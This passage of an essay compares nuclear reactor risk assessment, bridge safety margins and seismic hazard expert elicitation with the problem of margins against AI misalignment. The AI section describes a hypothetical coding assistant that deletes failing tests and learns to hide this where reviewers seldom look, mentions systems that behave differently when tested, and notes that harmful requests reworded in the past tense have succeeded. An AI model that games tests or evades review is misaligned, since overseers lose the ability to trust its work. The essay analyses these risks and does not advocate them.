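NRC staff had found a better starting point in the operating record of the shutdown system as a whole. In 659 reactor-years of American and foreign operation, one such system had failed, which the operators of a German plant discovered during a test. One failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of about 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a fault lasts two weeks on average before someone finds it, so the system is out of action for 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 0.00006, of the time. That is the probability that it will fail when needed, four to five times the figure in WASH-1400. The estimate depends on a single event, so the true value could easily be several times higher or lower.

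Rasmussen's team had borrowed many failure rates from other industries and had asked experts about some kinds of human error. The reviewers, Lewis and colleagues, accepted this use of judgment, pointing out that racetrack odds are only opinion and still match the results closely over time. But people who bet on horses see thousands of races, and the reviewers warned that judgment could go badly wrong where nobody had any experience, as with a burst in the steel vessel that holds the core.

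They could also learn from a recent accident. On 22 March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the plant had not followed the rules for separating their cables. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all 11 valves for lowering the pressure, and the only water still reaching the reactor came from a small pump designed for another job, but they repaired the valves in time. A reader of WASH-1400 would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

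Rasmussen's team later calculated that the fire had about one chance in 300 of melting the core. The team treated the timing of the last four valve failures as random, but those valves failed because the tank of compressed air they shared had run out. The reviewers noted that the same reasoning would give a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15% chance of going 500 on the next. A failure rate is a reasonable substitute for knowledge when failures have many unrelated causes, but here the engineers knew the cause and could have calculated when the air would run out.

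In response, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's public summary and accepted the criticism of the absolute risk figures. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis repeated that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

### Three Mile Island and the regulator's goals

Regulators had long concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Despite its faults, Rasmussen's WASH-1400 study found that small leaks, routine upsets and human error contributed much of the risk. In September 1978 the Lewis group complained that the NRC had not changed its research or its rules to reflect this finding.

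Six months later, all three occurred together at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, a routine upset. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, so coolant leaked out. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity.

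If Rasmussen's estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years was right, the accident came early. The Lewis group put American experience with the largest reactors at about 300 reactor-years in 1978, and at Rasmussen's rate the chance of a melt in that time is 1.5%. At the upper end of Rasmussen's range, one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, the chance is about 7%. One accident cannot show which rate is correct, but it makes the higher one more plausible.

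The NRC came to rely more on PRA after the accident. In 1986 it set the numerical goals that Rasmussen's team had left to others. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying from cancer. The agency later adopted one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a working limit for core damage. NUREG-1150, a new study of five plants, updated and extended Rasmussen's work. Lewis and colleagues had found the review of the original study inadequate, and in 1989 the NRC set up a special committee to review the new one.

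Even so, when the agency licenses a reactor, it combines the calculated probability with engineering judgment and fixed design rules. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture in all five industries it compared.

### Comparing the prediction with the record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and three accidents in that time have destroyed the cores of large commercial reactors. The first was at Three Mile Island. The second was at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, where a reactor exploded during a test. The third was at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, where an earthquake cut the grid connection, a tsunami flooded the backup generators, and three of the six reactors melted down.

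The count leaves out a few partial melts in early or experimental reactors, and including them would raise the observed rate. The reactor-year totals below are rounded.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Compared with one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 times higher |
| Melted or destroyed cores worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times higher |
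| Accidents worldwide except Chernobyl | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 times higher |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |

Every row gives a higher rate than Rasmussen's central estimate, but all fall within his range of one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. Chance could also explain part of the gap. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the expected number of accidents worldwide over 20,000 reactor-years would be one, and the probability of three or more would be about 8%. This calculation treats accidents as independent, so it counts Fukushima's three meltdowns, which had the same cause, as one accident. Assessing each reactor separately would miss that connection.

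Early comparisons of this kind were more favorable to the study. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study's predictions with operating experience and concluded that the core melt figure could not be too low. At the time, no one had yet inspected the Three Mile Island core by camera to see how much of it was gone.

The record is even less help in judging today's reactors, many of which have lower calculated frequencies than Rasmussen's. If a group of reactors has an accident rate of λ per reactor-year, the probability that it goes T reactor-years without an accident is e^(−λT). That probability falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The industry would therefore need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would take the world's 400 or so reactors about 70 years. For a rate of one in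 100,000, it would take about 700 years, and engineers would have replaced every reactor several times by then.

Reactor engineers can measure how often parts such as generators and valves fail, but they largely have to calculate a plant's overall probability of a meltdown. Operating experience can test that figure only to within a factor of several.

### Why Downer thinks airliners are different

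An obvious reply is that aviation overcame the same difficulty. Regulators approve new airliners based on calculated failure rates that are far too low to confirm by testing, and the airliners turn out to be about as reliable as calculated. Engineers can presumably do the same for reactors.

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, rejects the comparison, starting with the limits of testing. Regulators commonly require a critical aircraft system to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. Demonstrating this on one test system would take more than 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test parts to a lower standard and rely on redundancy. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 occasions, both should fail together only once in 100 million. This works only if the parts fail independently and the tests resemble real service in every way that matters. Downer argues that no further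 test can establish either condition at the levels required.

This reasoning implies that nobody should be able to predict the reliability of an airliner either. Downer thinks manufacturers succeed because they build large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, change the design gradually, and learn from failures in service, so they do not really depend on the calculation. Most of a new airliner's design already has a long service record. Reactors are too few and too varied to build up such a record, so nuclear engineers have to rely on the formal calculation.

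Reactors supply more evidence than a count of meltdowns suggests, although Downer is right that the two industries learn at very different speeds. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that when an accident requires several independent failures, the earlier steps happen often enough to study. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, for every accident there will be about 100 occasions when the first two fail and the third holds. Engineers can count those near misses and check them against the event tree. Common-cause failures are the exception because a single event can take a plant from normal running to disaster without earlier near misses, as happened at Fukushima.

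Defenders of the industry have replied that Fukushima and Chernobyl reveal little about other reactors, because the designs were old, the analysts had left out a hazard, or the regulators were lax. Some of these explanations are better than others. In *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster*, Downer (2014) regards them as a way to protect the credibility of risk assessment from the accidents that ought to damage it.

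The reply is strongest for Chernobyl. The Soviet reactor's power could surge as its cooling water boiled, and it had no Western-style containment building. Rasmussen's team didn't study that design or Soviet regulation.

The argument is weaker for Fukushima. The reactors that melted there were early American designs, but one of the two that Rasmussen's team analysed in detail, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, has the same type of containment. The hazard was also known by 1978, when Lewis and colleagues listed tsunamis among eight kinds of event that could disable many safeguards at once and advised plants to defend against each one directly. Lax regulation may well explain why the plant's owner did not build a higher sea wall, but the quality of regulation is part of the risk to people near a reactor, and fault trees do not include it.

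Nuclear Engineering International's *Fukushima* offers a more practical defence, tracing the disaster to the failure of backup cooling and arguing that plants can fix this with upgrades that need not be expensive. Some newer designs cool themselves by natural circulation, without pumps. If the industry corrects each weakness an accident exposes, the past rate of one accident in 6,700 reactor-years will overstate the future risk.

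That argument depends on accidents eventually revealing all the causes analysts have overlooked, and it fails if analysts keep overlooking others at the same rate. Fire was missing from the list of important causes before Browns Ferry, and the defences at Fukushima were too low for the tsunami. Two cases are too few to establish a rate. They are still a reason to add something to the calculated total for causes outside the tree, but nobody knows how much.

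The probability of restoring power is hard to estimate for a related reason. Downer recounts that when the lights went out at Fukushima, the operators borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges, and that the plant's emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater. Records of ordinary power cuts would have been a poor guide to how quickly the operators could recover.

### Disagreeing over one model

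The dispute over WASH-1400 was as bitter as many current arguments about technology, but its participants could say what they disagreed about and by how much. One of the seven reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove. At the other extreme, Science Applications, Inc. argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that WASH-1400's figures were probably 12 times too high and at worst a little less than four times too low. But it agreed with Lewis that the stated uncertainty was too small, and put the error at a factor of 13.

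Both sides were estimating the same quantity, so later evidence bears on both. If the correction factor of 12 applied to the core melt frequency, the true rate would be one in 240,000 per reactor-year. American reactors would then have had about a 2% chance of at least one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, but they had one in their first few hundred. Von Hippel's doubt has held up better, because the record is still not enough to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

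The analysis of individual failures could also be useful to people who distrusted the overall estimate. Rasmussen's team used event trees to analyse the pressurised water reactor and found that the largest contribution to its core melt frequency came from a problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors with that arrangement, although experts were still arguing about whether the overall estimate was too high or too low.

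## Margins against failures nobody has modelled

Engineers used safety factors long before anyone could calculate a reliability index or a core damage frequency. The customary factor for a Victorian railway bridge was 4, though its designer could not have put a probability on its collapse. If margins worked then, perhaps they do not need a shared failure model. AI developers could agree to leave plenty of room for error before they agree on what the errors might be.

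This is a serious objection, because it implies that a margin is most valuable exactly where knowledge runs out.

Engineers themselves have long argued about this. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats strength and load as statistical variables and concludes that no single value of the safety factor has engineering significance. On this view, the probability of failure should replace the safety factor. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposes a compromise in which the designer chooses an allowable risk, then adds an "uncertainty factor" to cover incomplete information and imperfect knowledge.

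In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, the philosophers Doorn and Hansson (2011) defend keeping both methods. They find PRA particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure achieves, but in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to produce an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, says the same of safe design in general.

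Suppose a designer expects a steel hanger to carry 25 tonnes and chooses one that can carry 100. The spare strength protects against an overweight truck, a poor weld, rust or an arithmetic error. The designer does not have to predict which of these will happen, or how often.

Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, distinguish variability from lack of knowledge. An engineer can describe how beams from one mill vary in strength by testing enough of them, but she cannot learn from those tests whether her theory of how they fail is wrong. Even reliability specialists keep some protection outside their calculations. Vrouwenvelder notes that they still rely, for example, on robustness design, which aims to stop local damage from spreading.

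### How a safety factor rule is justified

Drivers follow a simple safety rule when they stay three seconds behind the car in front. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, ask what could justify such a rule, and compare engineers' safety factors with those of toxicologists. Toxicologists find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals. They commonly divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 to protect pregnant women and other vulnerable groups. If the highest harmless dose in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the reference dose for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

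One justification for safety factors is that regulators cannot test a suspected poison on people and often have to decide before better evidence arrives. Another is that people have adjusted some factors over the years in response to events and new research, so a factor may have good reasons behind it that nobody now remembers. Clausen and Cantwell compare this process to looking for high ground blindfolded, feeling the slope at each step and forgetting the path already walked.

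They do not think these reasons make a rule reliable. In an invented example, a study finds that 4 milligrams is harmless to rats, and the rule divides this by 10 to approve 0.4 milligrams for people. But given the study's margin of error, the true figure for rats could be anywhere between 2 and 7.3 milligrams, and people might be a fifth as sensitive as rats or 13 times more so. The harmless dose for people could then be anything from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams. The rule might therefore approve more than twice the harmless dose, so a safety factor is not always cautious. Clausen and Cantwell call any verdict of "sufficiently safe" provisional.

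The rule also assumes that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. Toxicologists debate whether some substances cause more of a particular harm at low doses. If any do, a larger safety factor could move people closer to a harmful dose. A bridge designer who adds strength similarly assumes that this takes the bridge further from collapse. Added strength would have helped the Tay Bridge, but it did not help at Tacoma Narrows.

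### The Tay Bridge

Thomas Bouch designed a railway bridge almost two miles long across the Firth of Tay in Scotland. On 28 December 1879, a gale brought down its tallest section while a train was crossing, killing everyone on board. There were 59 known victims, and some estimates put the total at 75.

In 1869 Bouch wrote to the Board of Trade, which oversaw railway safety, for advice about wind. According to *Court of Inquiry Findings*, the Board's inspector, William Yolland, replied that it ignored wind on open lattice girders spanning up to 200 feet. Bouch later lengthened most of the tall spans to 245 feet, which saved the cost of a pier. In 1873 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, suggested an average wind pressure of 10 pounds per square foot for a suspension bridge planned for the Firth of Forth. Bouch used this figure for the Tay as well, and thought it so low that he made no special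 allowance for wind. *Wind Theory*, an engineering analysis of the collapse, notes that 10 was the lowest value anyone had recommended to him, and that French and American engineers were then using 40 to 50.

The official inquiry heard from experts who disagreed widely about the right figure.

| Who | Wind pressure before any safety factor, in pounds per square foot |
|---|---|
| Thomas Bouch, in his design | 10 |
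| William Pole, technical adviser to Bouch | 20 |
| Benjamin Baker, a bridge engineer | 28 |
| George Airy, after the collapse | 30 |
| Henry Law, engineering adviser to the Board of Trade | 50 |

Law wanted to multiply his figure of 50 by four. He told the inquiry that in important structures "the greatest possible margin should be taken", whether or not the estimate was fair. His testimony clearly supports Doorn and Hansson's position.

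The three commissioners found that the piers' diagonal bracing and its fastenings were too weak for the gale. Cast lugs attached the bracing to iron columns, and in tests even sound lugs broke at far lower loads than engineers had expected. Four of the 14 lugs tested were unsound. The chairman, Henry Rothery, called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained" and put most of the blame on Bouch. The other two commissioners signed a separate report that blamed nobody. One of them, Yolland, had given Bouch the advice about ignoring wind.

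A conventional margin might have saved the train. According to evidence given to the inquiry, a 60 mph wind exerts a pressure of 12.5 to 18 pounds per square foot. Pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so gusts of 80 mph, one modern estimate for that night, would have exerted about 22 to 32 pounds. If Bouch had applied the customary factor of 4 even to his own figure of 10 pounds, he would have needed bracing that could withstand 40. That would have left some reserve for bad castings, though perhaps not enough.

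Yolland and his colleague William Barlow pointed out that engineers had no accepted rule for wind pressure on railway structures, and asked the Board of Trade to establish one. Rothery thought the profession should settle the matter itself. The Board appointed a commission, which recommended designing for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot with a safety factor of 4, or 2 where only the structure's weight kept it from tipping over. Baker's later measurements at the Forth suggested that meteorologists had been overestimating wind pressure. Bridges that followed the rule were probably stronger and more expensive than they needed to be, but the overestimate didn't endanger anyone.

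The commission therefore set a useful margin without having a probability of failure and without waiting for the experts to agree on the load. The objection is right to that extent. But every expert accepted that wind pushes a bridge sideways and that stronger bracing resists the push. They knew the failure mode and the rule linking it to measurable quantities, and lacked only good data.

### Tacoma Narrows

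The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet and a deck only 39 feet wide. The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had proposed an $11 million design with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer of suspension bridges, replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep and cut the cost to $6.4 million. He relied on deflection theory, which accounts for how a long bridge's own weight helps steady it under traffic. The theory suggested that deep trusses would add little.

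The deck rose and fell in the wind even during construction, and workers nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. On the morning of 7 November, in winds of about 42 mph, the up-and-down motion suddenly changed to twisting. The roadway tilted up to 45 degrees one way, then the other. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water.

The federal government asked three engineers to investigate, and they delivered their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the following March. They concluded that the builders had not skimped and that the bridge could safely resist all the static, or steady, forces that designers usually considered, including wind. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints their conclusions. Another STRUCTURE article gives the original bridge's design wind speed as 120 mph. If that is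 right, the steady push of the wind on the day of the collapse was only about an eighth of what the designers had allowed for.

The wind did more than push. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* describes the twisting with a simplified equation:

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

- θ is the angle of the deck, θ′ is how fast the angle changes, and θ″ is how fast θ′ changes.
- b is the damping, meaning the bridge's own tendency to lose energy and settle down.
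- a is the effect of the wind on that tendency, which depends on wind speed.
- ω sets the rhythm at which the deck naturally twists.

In a light wind, a is negative, so the wind helps damp the deck's twisting. As the wind strengthens, a becomes positive and partly cancels the damping. Above a critical speed, which was around 40 mph for this bridge, a exceeds b and the deck enters what engineers call flutter. Each twist then draws more energy from the wind than the bridge can lose, and the size of the twists grows in proportion to e^((a − b)t/2), where t is time.

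The equation does not include the strength of the steel, which determines how far the deck can twist before it breaks but not whether the twisting grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deck starts with a twist of 1 degree and the wind doubles it every ten minutes. A deck that breaks at 32 degrees lasts 50 minutes, and one that breaks at 64 degrees lasts an hour. Doubling the twist the deck can withstand therefore adds ten minutes, whereas raising b above a makes the twisting die away. The twisting at Tacoma grew less regularly because other effects slowed it, but the bridge still broke.

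Physics textbooks long gave a different explanation, resonance, in which a force arrives in time with an object's natural rhythm, like pushes on a swing. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) describes how later researchers rejected it. The twisting kept growing as wind speed rose, whereas resonance would have peaked at one speed. The timing didn't fit resonance either. STRUCTURE magazine calculates that swirls of air leaving the deck would have pushed it about once a second, but an engineer with a stopwatch timed the last twists at five seconds each.

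### Unknown amounts and unknown kinds

Bouch did not know how hard the wind would push, whereas Moisseiff allowed for the push but overlooked the wind's other effects. A margin can cover an unknown amount of a known kind of stress, because added strength moves the structure further from failure, but it cannot cover a failure that added strength does not affect.

A margin can cover a failure that nobody has listed. Stronger bracing on the Tay Bridge would have made up for at least some of the foundry's badly cast lugs, even though Bouch said he did not know how bad they were. Doorn and Hansson's argument is strongest in cases like this, where many different faults, foreseen or not, reduce the same reserve of strength.

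Defenders of generous margins can also cite the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Light, flexible suspension bridges had failed in the wind in the early 19th century, and designers had responded with heavier and stiffer ones. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, leading designers of the 1930s thought of stiffening mainly as a defence against traffic and temperature changes. The profession had forgotten that it also protected bridges from flutter. Deflection theory was a better model of one kind of failure, but it allowed Moisseiff to remove that margin, which made the bridge more vulnerable to flutter. Bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's clumsier design believe it would still be standing.

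This is a good reason not to trim an old margin as soon as a new theory implies it is unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that margins protect against unknown failures. The old bridges were safe because their builders had added stiffness and weight, which happen to reduce flutter. Spending the same money on stronger steel in a thin deck would have given very little protection from it. Some of the protection was also deliberate, since John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 to be stable in wind.

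The Bridge Failure Database lists the cause of the Tacoma collapse as "limited knowledge". That describes the theory of 1940 fairly, but it understates what the profession had already seen. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a review of more than a century of suspension bridge failures. He wrote that the difficulties were not new and "had simply been forgotten". The previous major failure of this kind had occurred in 1889, before most designers of the 1930s began work.

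### Looking for a quantity like strength in AI

To build a margin against misalignment without agreeing on its cause, developers would need to add or remove something that reduces the danger whatever the cause. The obvious candidates are more testing, more training against bad behaviour and lower capability.

Testing has the advantage of requiring no theory. A tester can find a fault that nobody predicted, and a long run of clean results puts an upper limit on the plausible fault rate, just as accident-free years do for reactors.

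Testing a system does not strengthen it, so any improvement comes from what developers do with the results, including deciding not to release it. Test results also apply only to conditions like those tested. In February 1878, a government inspector spent three days examining the Tay Bridge in good weather and passed it for passenger trains. He noted that he would like to come back and watch a train cross in a high wind. More tests in calm weather would not have shown him how the bridge behaved in a gale. AI testers face the same problem, and it is worse if a system behaves differently when it detects a test.

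Training against bad behaviour is more like adding steel, because it changes the system itself. Developers reward good responses and penalise bad ones until the bad ones become rare. This works well enough for ordinary errors that economists can model it as a smooth curve, as Tsoy did for companies that buy chatbots. The benefit can also extend to requests outside the training examples, but it does not always do so, since some harmful requests have succeeded when reworded in the past tense.

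Developers can penalise only what they notice. Suppose a programming assistant sometimes deletes a test its code has failed, instead of repairing the code, and reviewers penalise it whenever they catch this. The assistant may learn to repair the code, or it may learn to delete tests only where reviewers seldom look. Reviewers catch fewer deletions in both cases, but in the second case more training has made the problem harder to find. The assumption that a larger margin is safer would then fail, as it does for a poison that does more harm at a lower dose. A developer who sees misalignment as ordinary error will expect the first result, while one who fears systems with hidden aims will worry about the second, so the two may disagree about whether extra training adds any margin.

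Limiting capability is the closest equivalent in AI to the extra strength in a Victorian bridge, because developers could do it without first settling whether misalignment comes from bad objectives, bad training data or something nobody has thought of. A system that cannot write working attack software will not do so, whether or not its developers intended its motives. Russell's account of incomplete objectives also supports limiting capability, since a weaker optimiser has less power to push variables its designers forgot to include in the objective to extreme values.

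Capability is still an awkward quantity to work with. It covers many skills, and a model that is mediocre at most tasks may be very good at breaking into computers. Users can also raise a model's capability after release by connecting it to new tools. Some failures become more likely as capability falls, because a weaker system is more prone to misread a medical record or misunderstand an instruction.

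Nobody knows where the dangerous level lies, so AI developers cannot measure how much margin they have. The engineers of 1880 had wind records, including a reading of 50 pounds per square foot at Greenwich, and could set their standard above that reading. When AI developers hold back a model, it may be far below the dangerous level, just short of it or already past it.

Another difficulty is that this margin would reduce capability, which is what an AI company sells. Stronger bracing made a bridge somewhat more expensive but no less useful. A company that thinks catastrophic misalignment is a fantasy would see no benefit in giving up part of its product, so it would have to take the danger more seriously before it accepted the margin. It would not need to accept any particular theory of how the failure happens.

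### What made the collapses instructive

The Tacoma collapse was unusually easy to study. The deck had been bouncing for months, and the bridge authority had already hired Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor, to investigate. He was on the bridge the morning it collapsed, with a film camera, a stopwatch and a surveyor's instrument. Everyone on the deck crawled to safety, and the only casualty was a dog that refused to leave a stranded car. Investigators also used the wreckage to trace the probable start of the twisting to a cable band that had slipped at mid-span.

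The Tay disaster killed many more people, but it too was limited in extent and had a cause that investigators could find. Divers located the train inside the fallen girders, and engineers tested pieces of the ironwork to breaking point. Suspicion then fell on Bouch's other work. When engineers load-tested his viaduct over the South Esk in 1880, it distorted so badly that they declared eight of its piers unsafe, and the railway had to rebuild the viaduct before opening the line.

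Engineers acted on the Tacoma collapse before they could fully explain it. The replacement bridge opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep and grates in the roadway to let the wind through. Researchers did not apply flutter theory to bridge decks in detail until around 1971, and WSDOT reports that experts still disagree about parts of the collapse. The US government now requires a wind tunnel test of the preliminary design of every bridge built with federal money.

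Othmar Ammann, one of the three federal investigators of the Tacoma Narrows collapse, wrote that a structure of unprecedented size raises problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide. Engineers must then rely on judgment and accept the resulting failures "as a price for human progress". The Tacoma collapse destroyed the bridge and killed a dog, but no people died. Many AI failures also do limited damage and are easy to trace, as when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy. But a catastrophically misaligned system could hide what it was doing, run as thousands of copies at once, and do too much damage for anyone to try a second design.

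## Kinds of expert disagreement, and how earthquake hazard was settled

After the Tay Bridge disaster, a commission set a margin that covered every expert's estimate of the wind pressure. Other disagreements are harder to cover with a margin. Experts may disagree over the value of a parameter, which model is right, whether a hazard exists, or what counts as evidence.

### What a margin can absorb

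A parameter is a number in an agreed model, such as the wind pressure in the Tay calculation. When experts disagree about a parameter, a designer can build for more than the highest estimate without deciding who is right.

A safety margin may also be large enough to cover a disagreement over which model is right. Seismologists have several formulas for how quickly shaking fades with distance from an earthquake. For the same site, one formula might predict a peak acceleration of 0.1g and another 0.25g, where g is the acceleration of a falling object. A reactor built to withstand 0.3g is safe under either formula, because both predict the same quantity and 0.3g exceeds both predictions. The same approach would have failed at Tacoma Narrows, where the rival models concerned different quantities.

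When experts disagree over whether a hazard exists, they have no agreed load to which a safety margin can be applied. A geologist who thinks a fault near a reactor is inactive expects no load from it, and multiplying zero by a safety factor of 4 still gives zero. The owner can strengthen the plant anyway, but that means siding with the geologists who think the fault is active.

Disagreements over evidence leave the designer in a similar position. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, imagine a geologist who finds traces of prehistoric earthquakes in the Wabash Valley in the American Midwest and concludes that large earthquakes strike there every 250 to 500 years. Other specialists may ask how he knows that earthquakes left the traces, or that the earthquakes were large. If they reject this type of trace altogether, more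 of it will not persuade them, and the designer has no agreed figure to add a margin to.

The dispute over misalignment is largely about whether the hazard exists and what would count as evidence of it. Earthquake specialists have faced both questions, and in the eastern United States they found a way to give engineers a usable answer.

### How engineers estimate earthquake hazard

Large earthquakes are rare east of the Rocky Mountains, and scientists do not understand their causes there well. The designers of American reactors used a deterministic method, choosing a severe earthquake for each site and designing for its shaking. Engineers have since adopted a more comprehensive probabilistic method, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Design and Seismic* (2011). This method estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed any given level, and engineers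 can use the estimate in a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as the frequency of an initiating event.

The analyst starts with a map of sources, which are faults or regions where earthquakes begin. For each source she multiplies the number of earthquakes per year by the share that would shake the site harder than the chosen level, then adds up the sources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nearby source produces 0.02 sizeable earthquakes a year and one in 100 of them exceeds 0.2g at the site. A distant source produces 0.1 a year, of which one in 2,000 exceeds 0.2g. The total is

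0.02 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00025 per year

or once in 4,000 years.

The number of earthquakes at each source usually follows the Gutenberg–Richter relationship:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

Here N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude m or greater, a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. With a = 3 and b = 1, the source has an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every 10 years and one of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years. Seismologists can check the first figure against records. For the second, records in the eastern United States cover only about 300 years, and only the last few decades include instrument measurements.

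### The Livermore and EPRI studies

In 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested in a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that someone should assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. According to the NRC's *Issue 194*, the NRC funded a study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory in California, and recommended that the nuclear industry carry out its own. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, did the second study. Both groups finished in the late 1980s.

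| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The NRC | A consortium of nuclear utilities |
| Reactor sites | 69 | 56 |
| Who described the earthquake sources | 11 individual experts | Six teams of geoscientists |
| Who described how shaking fades | Five experts | The project's own analysts, using a weighted set of three models |

The two studies generally agreed on the median hazard, the value with half the estimates above it and half below. But Hanks (1997) reported in *Imperfect science* that their mean hazards differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites.

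A mean can behave like this when a few estimates are very high. If five experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 490 in a million, the median is 3 and the mean is 100. If the last expert changes 490 to 10, the mean drops to 4 and the median stays at 3. Livermore had used only five experts on how shaking fades, and one of them differed so much from the others that analysts comparing the studies reported results with and without him.

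The gap mattered because regulators and plant owners needed to know which reactors required further work. The two studies ranked the sites consistently, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 94-32* (1994), so regulators and owners could still tell which sites were more dangerous than others. But they could not tell from a ranking whether even the most dangerous site needed strengthening.

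NRC staff blamed the way each group had carried its experts' uncertainty through the calculation. Budnitz and colleagues, who reviewed the episode later, also suspected that the cause lay more in procedure than in geology, but thought nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation.

### Asking the experts again

Livermore consulted its experts again in 1992 and 1993. In the original study, they had given estimates of a and b on questionnaires, with a range of uncertainty for each. Few people can judge what such ranges imply for large earthquakes.

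For the source with a = 3 and b = 1, an expert might think a could be as high as 3.4 and b as low as 0.9. Each value may be reasonable alone, but together they give an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every 800 years instead of every 10,000. They also give six times as many earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, which the records would contradict. An expert who saw these results would reject the combination, but a computer that draws a and b separately will include it.

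In the new interviews, Livermore's staff showed each expert the recorded earthquakes and the curves his earlier answers implied. They then asked directly how many earthquakes he expected at two magnitudes, one small and one large. They also stopped asking the ground-motion experts for formulas and instead asked how hard the ground would shake in specific cases, such as 10 kilometres from a magnitude 5 earthquake.

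The experts' preferred earthquake rates changed little, but their uncertainty shrank at every magnitude. Sobel (1994), in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, reported that the mean hazard at 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The new earthquake rates alone reduced it by a factor of about 5. The new shaking estimates made no difference at some sites and cut the hazard tenfold at others.

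This brought Livermore's estimates much closer to EPRI's, although gaps remained, especially at sites with few earthquakes and sites on soil. It also showed how much the first estimates had depended on the questions put to the experts. Livermore had not asked them to redraw their maps of earthquake sources, and no new earthquake explains so large a drop. Most of the drop came from asking the experts about things they could check.

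A sceptic could fairly point out that the revision moved the regulator's figures towards EPRI's lower ones, which the industry had paid for. The change was justified because the old procedure allowed earthquake rates that conflicted with the record, but agreement with EPRI did not prove that either study was right.

### The committee's remedy

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had also served on the Lewis review of reactor risk. Some of the people involved wanted the committee to decide which study was correct. It chose instead to write a method that would let different groups studying the same site get answers that overlap within their stated uncertainty.

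Budnitz and colleagues thought earlier studies had confused several jobs that experts do, and they gave each a name:

- A proponent argues for one hypothesis.
- An evaluator judges how credible every serious hypothesis is, including those she dislikes.
- A resource expert knows a particular set of data, such as the faults around one site.
- An integrator combines the judgments into one result and takes responsibility for it.

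One person may do several of these jobs at different stages, but must know which one they are doing at the time. For minor questions, a single integrator can read the literature and decide. For the most contentious questions, the committee recommended a panel of evaluators led by a small team that runs the discussion and integrates the results.

The panel first reviews the data together, so that nobody relies on records the others have not seen. Proponents then apply their models to the same cases. The evaluators question them, make their own estimates and revise those estimates after discussion. A participant may have to explain an opponent's reasoning to the opponent's satisfaction, and organisers of structured debates among AI forecasters have also tried to get participants to do this.

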